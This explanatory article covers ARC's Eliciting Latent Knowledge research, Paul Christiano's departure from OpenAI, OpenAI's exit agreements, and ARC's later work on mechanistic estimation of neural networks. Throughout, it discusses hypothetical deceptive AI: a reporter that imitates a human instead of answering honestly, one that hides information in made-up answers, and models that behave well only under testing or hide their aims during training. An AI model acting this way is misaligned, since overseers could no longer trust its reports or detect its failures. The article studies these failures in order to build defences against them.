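The largest prize in the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who suggested that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. For example, a thief might rob the room ten times, raising a screen in front of the camera twice as fast each time. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine robberies, but in the tenth the screen moves too fast. A human simulator would report nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although the tenth robbery is almost the same as the ninth. One could therefore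 penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

ARC answered that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely alters the predictor's internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would change sharply too.

The largest group of successful entries proposed rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. An honest reporter passes on things that aren't visible in the video, so it should help more than a dishonest one. But a dishonest reporter can pass on the same information by encoding it in its answers. If people don't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, for example, the reporter can use made-up answers about it as signals. Entrants tried to prevent this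 by limiting the questions or checking answers for consistency, and ARC had to make further pessimistic assumptions to defeat those versions.

Another group proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a simple predictor, honest translation might be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic about AI honesty for much the same reason. In its counterexample, the predictor starts to use a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world. An honest reporter then needs a new translation for that part, and adding a human simulator may be simpler.

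The number and quality of entries surprised ARC, and some of the ideas and counterexamples were new to it. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. This may mean that ARC had already found most of the natural ideas, or that people who have just read the same long report tend to think along the same lines.

The judging was informal, and ARC apologised for "plenty of mistakes" that it had no time to correct. One entrant said that ARC had dismissed his fifth proposal with a counterexample that didn't apply to it.

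### Criticisms and replies

Readers of *ARC's first technical report*, the post that introduced the work, asked what makes an answer unambiguous. ARC counted a case against a method only if the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew that it was wrong. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds. An AI that searches hard enough might find cases where human concepts stop making sense.

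Cotra explained that people wouldn't have to understand everything. If a robber used some unknown technology, the reporter would only have to convey that the diamond was no longer in the room. ARC had no precise definition of an unambiguous question. It accepted that one might turn out to be useful, but thought it could do without one for now because existing methods failed in cases where nobody would dispute the answer.

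*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, raises a different problem. It describes cases in which the diamond's position is clear and could be worked out from the plan, yet even a direct translator would say the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where it is. This limits what a solution would achieve, because an honest reporter can pass on only what the predictor represents.

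Nate Soares of MIRI made the most sweeping criticism in a 2022 essay, which Scott Alexander quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Soares argued that ELK misses the hard part of alignment. He expected AI systems to take a "sharp left turn", rapidly becoming very capable in many new areas. The new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as human technology came from culture rather than genes, in which case developers couldn't easily train away any resulting problems. The AI's concepts might also become unreadable. Someone who had used brain scans to follow the evolution of mammals might understand their vision quite well, but be lost when one species invented language and mathematics. A reporter that kept up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would have to keep it honest through the same rapid change.

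Christiano answered that this was too vague to help. ARC regularly wrote down specific ways in which an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or continued learning after release, and asked whether a given method would keep up. He had found real problems this way, but none that ruled the approach out. He also rejected the idea that the reporter is a separate AI that decodes an alien mind. ARC usually considered a single step of training and asked how to find a good reporter after that step, given a good one before it.

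Another commenter thought Christiano was assuming that finding the right concrete version of the problem is easy, when that might be the hardest part. Christiano compared the objection to telling a cryptographer not to bother with man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts messages between two people, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought people learn about a deep problem by working on particular cases of it. But he agreed that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that every plan fails for a reason nobody can turn into a concrete story. He didn't know of such an argument and said he was very interested in hearing one.

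Neither man could show that the other was wrong. Soares's argument depends on a prediction about how AI will develop, and ARC's method cannot test that prediction because it can only find failures that someone can describe.

To a contest participant who later reviewed the report, it seemed strange to reject a proposal because of one counterexample. He would have ranked proposals by how much each reduces the risk. ARC's main reason for the strict standard was that a method that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. He had read ARC's reasons and wasn't convinced. He also found that many people didn't understand how ELK fitted into a larger plan, or what would remain to be done if ARC solved it.

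The same reviewer thought the report had done a lot for the field. In January and February 2022, it was one of the main topics among alignment researchers in Berkeley. They held weekend retreats about it and discussed their proposals over lunch. It gave many junior researchers their first chance to try theoretical work. The reviewer persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK with him, and she later joined Anthropic.

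### Staff, money and model evaluations

ARC grew a little more slowly than Christiano had guessed in spring 2021. When it published *ARC is hiring!* around the time of the contest, its research staff were Christiano and Xu, and they hoped to add one or two people in early 2022. ARC offered $150,000 to $400,000 a year and didn't require a research background. It most wanted people who would enjoy proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the report, so the contest was a good way to find them.

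Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, recommended a $265,000 grant to ARC in March 2022, slightly less than ARC awarded in the contest. In November it recommended a further $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022).

Earlier in 2022 ARC had also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt in November, owing its customers billions of dollars. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not ARC was legally required to return it. ARC found the decision easy because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters who would replace the funding. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

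In 2022 ARC started a second project, ARC Evals, in which Beth Barnes led a team that tested large language models for dangerous abilities. Christiano's founding announcement had mentioned experiments and forecasting as possible later work, but not this kind of testing. The project became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023.

### ELK at the end of 2023

In April 2022, after about nine months of work on ELK, Xu wrote that ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by some "simple trick" but had not run into anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about one in three. Christiano had said 50 percent four months earlier, but these were rough guesses by different people, so the difference doesn't show that ARC had become more pessimistic.

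By the end of that year ARC was concentrating on how to reason about a system when no proof is available, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. The December 2021 forecast had therefore come true only in a weak sense. ARC understood better why particular methods fail and had a new approach, but that approach started from a problem that was also unsolved.

At the end of 2023, ARC still had no training method that survived its own counterexamples, and no general argument that such a method is impossible. Christiano had said in 2021 that he would count such an argument as a success too. ARC did have a much more exact statement of the problem and a long list of plausible methods, each with a case in which it fails.

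Others have since argued that the answer is no. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) presents an impossibility result that applies even when training feedback is perfect. The problem has remained central to ARC's work, and in 2026 its website still referred readers to the 2021 report for an explanation of its research agenda.

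## What came out about the exit between 2022 and 2024

While ARC was working on ELK, many people outside OpenAI believed that most of its alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, tried to correct this belief in August 2022. In the discussion that followed, Christiano criticised the company in a way he had not when he explained his exit in 2021.

### Who stayed on the Reflection team

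Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) describes the Reflection team as the main alignment group at the time of the Anthropic split, apart from the people working on interpretability. It reports that twenty months later, four of the team's seven members still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Christiano was one of the three who had left.

One commenter agreed that this was literally true but thought it would mislead readers. The commenter said that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in other jobs, including engineering. These people disagreed strongly with the company's leaders, mostly about safety, and Dario Amodei took a substantial number of engineers and researchers with him when he left, according to the commenter. Another critic wrote that the count played down an exodus of safety-minded staff who thought the leaders were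 too reckless.

Hilton then added a note that the count alone did not fully describe the split, which was more complicated than he could explain. He had already acknowledged in the post that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after Chris Olah left, and the count leaves out the interpretability group.

The count is therefore weak evidence about why Anthropic's founders left, but more useful for judging Christiano's exit. If his team had shared the founders' complaints, at least one or two of its members would probably have followed them, and none had. But the founders may not have wanted people from his team, or may have failed to persuade them.

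Hilton also wrote that OpenAI's leaders mostly let researchers choose their own directions, and that he expected them to welcome anyone talented enough to lead a new alignment effort. If this was already true in 2020, Christiano could probably have started a theory group there. He did not list his reasons for thinking OpenAI a poor place for theory, but they would then have to be about something other than whether its leaders would allow the work.

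Hilton was describing the company in 2022, though, and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of his post. In March 2026 he added that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI, but he did not withdraw the head count. He also warned readers that the company and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

### Christiano's criticism of OpenAI

A reader of Hilton's post asked why OpenAI's leaders would build a technology they thought might end life on Earth. Christiano replied in the comments that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere believed dangerous AI was coming mostly because of better hardware and other companies' research. They thought who built it, and how, mattered more than whether it arrived a little sooner.

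He then wrote that he thought OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive noticeably sooner and had not adequately considered the downside of doing so. Many safety-focused staff had objected to decisions that sped up AI development. He wrote that "this is ultimately related to many departures though not directly my own".

Christiano's remark is the most direct evidence on whether he left in protest. In 2021 he had said little about why other people left, and had only praised OpenAI's applied alignment work. In the later comment he agreed with part of the critics' case against OpenAI and said that it explained many of the other exits, but denied that it directly explained his. He probably wasn't denying this to avoid offending the company, since the rest of the comment was critical of it.

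The word "directly" leaves room for an indirect effect. In the 2021 online Q&A, he had said that staying became less useful to him after many of the people he talked with left. If some of them left over decisions that sped up AI, those decisions contributed to his exit, whether or not he would have left over them himself.

Christiano saw some benefit in the company's early work. Staff at OpenAI often argued that slowing down would create a "hardware overhang", meaning that if researchers built powerful AI later, when computers were cheaper, they could scale it up very suddenly. In hindsight, Christiano thought this effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed the benefit of any extra safety research the field could have done in the meantime. But he thought other downsides of speed were larger still, such as giving the safety community less time to grow.

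He also defended WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. A commenter considered it one of the company's most harmful projects because it encouraged researchers to train AI systems to act on the internet. Christiano replied that he had joined informal discussions about this risk and had found the case for concern very weak. He thought people on the project would probably have listened to a strong case. He feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases, despite quite good arguments against them.

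### His defence of the applied work

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the new year some people in AI safety were criticizing RLHF because they thought it had helped start a commercial race. Christiano responded to them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI.

He explained that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it to take actions they judge good. He expected problems with this method, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic method was practical, so that people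 could start working on solutions to them.

Christiano's first idea was to use feedback generated by a program, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he had expected. By the time he and the team had written the 2020 paper on summaries, RLHF seemed ready for use in products. Some members of the team began applying it there, and a separate team under Ryan Lowe later took over this work.

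Christiano wrote one sentence about his departure, saying that he left "to return to focusing on theory" and that Jan Leike took over. He had given the same explanation in 2021. The surrounding history makes his timing a little easier to understand, because he had joined OpenAI to show that a method worked and had largely done so by the end of 2020.

The essay considers several criticisms of RLHF. The most serious is that it makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding back useful methods would only lead to more abrupt progress later, when people realised what the models could do.

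His 2023 claim about the bottom line, which played down the commercial value of the best-known alignment method, fits awkwardly with his hiring post of October 2020. In that post he tried to recruit people by telling them that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI financially. The two statements are compatible if cheaper methods could have fixed most of the problem.

A commenter made a similar complaint, estimating that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter also recalled, with some uncertainty, that Christiano had once thought RLHF quite unlikely to have such a large effect.

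Christiano replied that OpenAI had already sold two closely related models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and that the difference between them was modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, was easy for anyone to try, and appeared when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect, and that people would have noticed how capable the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He accepted that one could reasonably call releasing ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but not that RLHF was responsible for all the investment that followed.

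In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano wrote that he would "wildly guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 placed him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. Neither is based on a measurement, nor is the commenter's figure of $10 billion.

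Other critics said that RLHF hides problems. A model trained to avoid looking bad may still do harm that people can't see, and its good behaviour may give developers a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying behaviour, and that RLHF produces realistic examples of the failure he most wanted to study, in which a model misleads the people judging it. He expected developers without RLHF to use cruder fixes rather than look for a deeper solution.

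Some critics thought the approach was hopeless, so a first step along it was worthless. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful objection if true. But he wrote that most of the arguments for it applied only to AI systems beyond human level, and that it wasn't clear how far beyond. He also didn't think anyone had shown that models would probably learn to behave well in training while concealing other aims. He regarded that as an open question for experiments, and said the existing arguments could not justify 90 percent confidence rather than 50.

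In the essay, Christiano still stood behind his applied work and thought that further work on improving RLHF would do more good than harm, so the essay doesn't support the idea that he left because he regretted that work. He had an obvious interest in defending several years of his own research, but the essay's account of why he left agrees with what he had written before ChatGPT existed, when he had much less to defend.

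### A trustee of Anthropic

In September 2023 Anthropic named Christiano one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust so that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board. He stepped down in April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce.

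By then Beth Barnes's team at ARC had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. This work was close to what Christiano had planned in 2021, when he said he hoped to advise AI companies from outside.

The trusteeship suggests that he thought Anthropic worth helping to oversee. It is weak evidence about why he left OpenAI in January 2021, because he became a trustee more than two and a half years later and was never an Anthropic employee. The role gave him a reason from 2023 to be careful in public about OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, and his government job gave him a stronger one.

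### The exit agreements

In May 2024, it emerged that many former OpenAI staff may not have been free to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a highly restrictive contract. If they didn't sign fairly quickly, they risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes the choice as one between giving up what could be millions of dollars and agreeing not to criticise OpenAI.

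*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the main clauses. Employees who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. They also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain their silence. They accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might suffer from a breach.

OpenAI's second form of leverage was its control over share sales. Its shares were not publicly traded, so former staff could sell them only in sales the company arranged, and it could exclude people from those sales. Some former staff had as little as seven days to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

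Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. According to Gizmodo, Vox then published documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, with terms that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the terms.

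On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress it had caused. The company made an exception where the promise was mutual. Hilton guessed that this exception covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

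Hilton, who by then worked at ARC, had been subject to one of the agreements until that month. Barnes also confirmed that she had signed one when she left OpenAI. She had assumed it couldn't possibly cover true and reasonable criticism, and said fear of losing money never affected her decisions. But she thought having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her promises and can be trusted with confidential information.

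### Whether Christiano signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* accompanied a list of former staff, more than 500 of whom may have signed non-disparagement agreements. Its compilers worried most about people who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, and named Christiano as an example, along with Jack Clark of Anthropic and three others. They did not claim that any of the five had signed. They asked people free of such agreements to say so publicly.

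Several people reported their status to the compilers, who removed Geoffrey Irving, Christiano's predecessor on the Reflection team, after he said he had never been under such an agreement, and Barnes after she reported her release. Christiano's name stayed on the list, which suggests that the compilers had not heard from him but doesn't show whether he signed, refused or was never offered an agreement. Irving had left OpenAI only about a year before Christiano and reported having no agreement, so Christiano can't be assumed to have had one.

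Even if Christiano did sign, he had probably been released from the agreement by June 2024. Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not been released, apart from people with mutual agreements. She guessed that OpenAI had released everyone the compilers named, if they had ever been bound. Few people announced their release. Hilton thought this was partly because the legal position was still unclear and OpenAI might have other ways to retaliate, and partly because most people did not want to be publicly linked to a controversy. One former employee asked OpenAI for permission first, because the release did not clearly allow him to admit that the agreement had existed.

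A contract of this kind mainly affects what one can learn from a former employee's silence. Suppose that half of the people with a serious complaint about a company would normally voice it. If a former employee then says nothing, the odds that he has a complaint fall by half. If a contract keeps everyone quiet, his silence doesn't change the odds. It isn't a sign of a hidden complaint either, because people with no complaint are also silent.

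Christiano still criticised OpenAI publicly in 2022, while the agreements were in force. He wrote that it had not adequately considered the cost of speeding up AI and that he feared it would take risks against good advice. If he was bound by an agreement, he must have read it much as Barnes did. An agreement might still have kept him from harsher or more personal remarks, for instance about Altman. But it can't easily explain why he volunteered, while criticising the company, that its decisions were not directly the reason he left.

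Ordinary confidentiality duties may have limited Christiano more than the non-disparagement clause did. Barnes thought these duties did more to keep safety criticism private, because they cover anything an employee saw inside the company. They would be enough to explain why Christiano never described the "safety-relevant shakeups" of early 2021. OpenAI's 2024 releases from non-disparagement did not remove them.

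Unlike Christiano, Leike criticised OpenAI publicly as he left, in the same week as Piper's first report. He had commented on the draft of Hilton's largely favourable 2022 post. In 2023 OpenAI promised his Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but according to press reports the team never received it. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving.

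## ARC's search for explanations of neural networks, 2022 to 2026

ARC's researchers wanted to know how to make a well-founded guess about a calculation that is too complicated to prove much about. The problem looks more like pure mathematics than AI safety, but they took it up as a way forward on ELK, and it grew into ARC's main programme. They had been working on it for well over a year when OpenAI released its former staff from their agreements in 2024.

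### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) traces many of these beliefs to the habit of assuming independence by default. If you know how likely A and B are, but not how they are related, you multiply their probabilities to estimate the chance of both. If you later notice a connection, you revise the estimate.

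Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, which suggests there are infinitely many twin primes. The estimate needs correcting because a prime x is almost always odd, which makes x + 2 odd too and doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but the known corrections together raise the original figure by about 30 percent.

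The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is absurd because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic argument can therefore strongly support a false conclusion until somebody points out what it missed. Christiano and colleagues accepted this, and even expected that a valid new argument would sometimes make an estimate worse. But heuristic arguments are much easier to find than proofs. After looking at a random sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory, the group guessed that it could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, though it warned readers not to take the figure too seriously.

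A computer can check a proof line by line, but no existing program can take a set of heuristic arguments, some of them in conflict, and return the best guess they support. Christiano and colleagues called such a program a heuristic estimator and listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and giving it the same argument twice shouldn't change its answer. They knew of no estimator with all six properties and left finding one as an open problem.

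This work applies to ELK because a neural network is also a calculation too complicated for proofs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond in the vault and the network that predicts what the cameras will show. If ARC had a heuristic argument for why the predicted video keeps showing the diamond during training, it would amount to saying that the diamond is there and the cameras work. A program could then check whether the same argument accounts for the prediction for each new plan. If the diamond appears on screen because someone has tampered with a camera, the network reaches its prediction in a different way, and the program raises an alarm. This method doesn't require translating the network's concepts into human ones, which was the difficulty with the honest reporter in the 2021 report. Mark Xu discussed the idea with Filan (2023), including the hope that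 a formal theory of heuristic arguments would give a mathematical definition of such an anomaly.

### Mechanistic estimation

For about three years, ARC had no good way to tell whether an explanation was good enough. In 2025 it settled on a narrower goal that it could measure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to predict a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computing.

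ARC calls its alternative to random sampling mechanistic estimation, which means working out the average from the network's weights. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, illustrates this with the share of numbers up to about a billion (2³⁰) that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the numbers split evenly and independently. It treats the 1,000 checks as evidence about only those numbers, so it moves its estimate from 50 percent by about two millionths of a percentage point. The true share is very close to half, so the mechanistic estimate is better here. If the numbers had a hidden pattern, that estimate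 could be badly wrong, and would stay wrong until someone supplied an argument that identified the pattern.

Mechanistic estimation is useful if a model might be behaving well only because it is being tested. It aims to explain why the model behaved well, whereas sampling would treat a million instances of good behaviour as enough to conclude that the model is good.

Rare events are the other reason to look for an alternative. If a model does something catastrophic with probability p, and you run it N times and count, the typical relative error of your estimate is about

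1/√(pN).

Estimating a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe with an error of 10 percent takes about 100 million runs, enough to see about 100 catastrophes. Each run may also take a lot of computation, because a group of other AI systems might have to examine the output to decide whether it was catastrophic. A physicist who visited ARC in late 2025 pointed out in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that one in a million isn't safe enough for a system that billions of people use for years.

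Suppose someone reads a network's weights and finds that a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing even one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but ARC estimates that about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. This method needs fewer runs only because the conditions are known to be independent, and that has to be true of the network. If the network had learned to make all three happen together, the estimate would be too low by a factor of up to a trillion.

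### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that mechanistic estimation can always match sampling, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. If a network's output has variance V over random inputs, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. According to the principle, any kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that takes no more time than those N runs, up to a constant factor, and whose squared error is on average no larger than V/N. The estimator uses an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the network's list of weights.

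The first version of the principle allowed an "explanation" to simply state the right answer. ARC fixed this by requiring a single explanation to help answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimator has to be able to use these explanations, but people don't have to understand them. ARC expects them to be as large as the networks and perhaps just as unreadable. Most other researchers who study the insides of neural networks hope to understand at least parts of the networks.

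One of ARC's examples, a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs yes or no, shows why it finds the principle plausible. A simple heuristic argument predicts that the circuit outputs yes half the time, but the real figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the gap, which is too large to be chance. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs and so become correlated, in which case an explanation can include that correlation. Or only the first 10 bits may matter, leaving just 1,024 cases that happen to come out slightly uneven, and the estimator has time to check them all. ARC's intuition is that every such gap has one of these two causes, or a mixture of both.

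An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains. The program is allowed to use about as much computing as the training does, which would roughly double the cost of training. ARC considers that a small price for avoiding a catastrophe, though a developer in a close race might disagree.

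ARC reported its first results under the new standard in 2025. It had matched sampling on several problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how much of a high-dimensional sphere is left after a series of random cuts through its centre. It also thought it had an algorithm for random neural networks.

### Random networks

The full result for random networks came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Christiano is one of the paper's two senior authors. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running it.

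The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network at once. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the units, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. This is easy, because the inputs follow a bell curve.
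2. Work out how the first layer's weights change them, for which there is an exact formula.
3. Work out how the activation function changes them. This is the rule each unit applies to its total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The algorithm approximates the rule by a sum of polynomials and drops the smaller terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, apply the final weights, and read off the average output.

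The user chooses K, the number of orders of cumulants to track. With n units in each layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so the method works best on wide networks. When a unit is paired with itself, the terms dropped in step 3 aren't small, so the algorithm must treat those cases separately. Without this and one other adjustment, the error didn't shrink as width increased.

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough error target, the best version of the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran each network about 17 billion times.

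In networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The comparison slightly favors the method because it counts operations rather than running time, and some minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

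The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. The researchers changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that its output was the probability of an unusual event. With the computing needed for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. With the same computing, the mechanistic estimate was off by less than 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000. By the formula above, sampling would need about six million runs to match that accuracy.

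All of these networks were untrained, so they had no learned skills or hidden motives to explain. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues did use the method to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights became less random as it learned.

ARC is betting that it can learn to handle random networks first and then adapt its methods to each step of training. When readers asked why, it answered that a trained network keeps all the mess of a random one and adds structure to it. Researchers who study trained networks can often explain only part of a behaviour, and they can't tell whether the important part lies in the complicated remainder. This is a good reason to want a theory of the mess, but it doesn't ensure that the theory will still work once training has added structure.

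### The estimation challenge

ARC's paper leaves the problem unsolved for deep networks. ARC made that case into a public contest, run jointly with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants write a program that estimates the average output of random networks within a fixed limit on computation. They may use any method, including sampling, and any amount of help from AI. ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

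In the warm-up round the networks had 8 hidden layers, and the leading entries seemed to build on ARC's own algorithm. Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, used networks with 32 hidden layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Phase 2 offered another $100,000 and closed on 17 October 2026. Its networks were four times as wide and half as deep, which AIcrowd said was meant to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

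The Phase 1 outcome is evidence against ARC's expectation, from the kind of open test ARC had asked for. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist that nobody found in a few weeks. The new dimensions make Phase 2 a good test of whether people can improve on ARC's algorithm, but a weaker test of whether mechanistic methods win in general. ARC also set aside separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the ideas that taught it most, and wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

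### Trained networks

ARC's results for trained networks have so far been limited to very small models. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), each trained on a simple task. Large language models have billions of parameters. ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It counts a model as explained if it can estimate the model's accuracy from the weights.

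The smallest model it describes has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions and worked out what the model does in each. This gave almost exactly that error rate with a handful of calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so this approach soon becomes impractical. For a model with 32 parameters that takes three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling.

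The next model ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others find the largest number with one of the inputs left out. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a larger model that is right 99 percent of the time. Most of the other 11 units are too densely connected to analyze this way. ARC still can't estimate the trained model's accuracy as well as sampling can, and ARC would consider doing so "a major research breakthrough".

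ARC has also made partial progress on very wide networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained. In 2025 it thought it knew what the explanation should contain and how to learn it during training, but it didn't yet have an efficient way to calculate the answer from the explanation in every case.

### The plan and its gaps

Winer's post, the newest on ARC's blog, describes how the parts of this research should eventually work together. A program would monitor a powerful model during training, detect new structure as it appears in the weights, and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would calculate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to reduce that probability, even if they had never seen a catastrophe.

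The program has to track the training because a finished network may be impossible to read. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code in a reasonable amount of time, beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could end up scrambled in this way, studying them after training would be useless.

Winer, speaking only for himself, writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". He says ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data, or on what exactly a model should be aligned to. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the original link with ELK, has mostly been set aside. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and Winer can't say how it would work.

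### Two bets

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he wrote that the plan rests on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists are often surprised by the result of a calculation, but in nearly every case someone eventually finds an argument that predicts it. Neural networks seem to be an exception. Researchers can measure how often a language model solves random maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks this is only because the models are much more complicated than anything mathematicians have tried to explain, and he considers the bet very likely to succeed.

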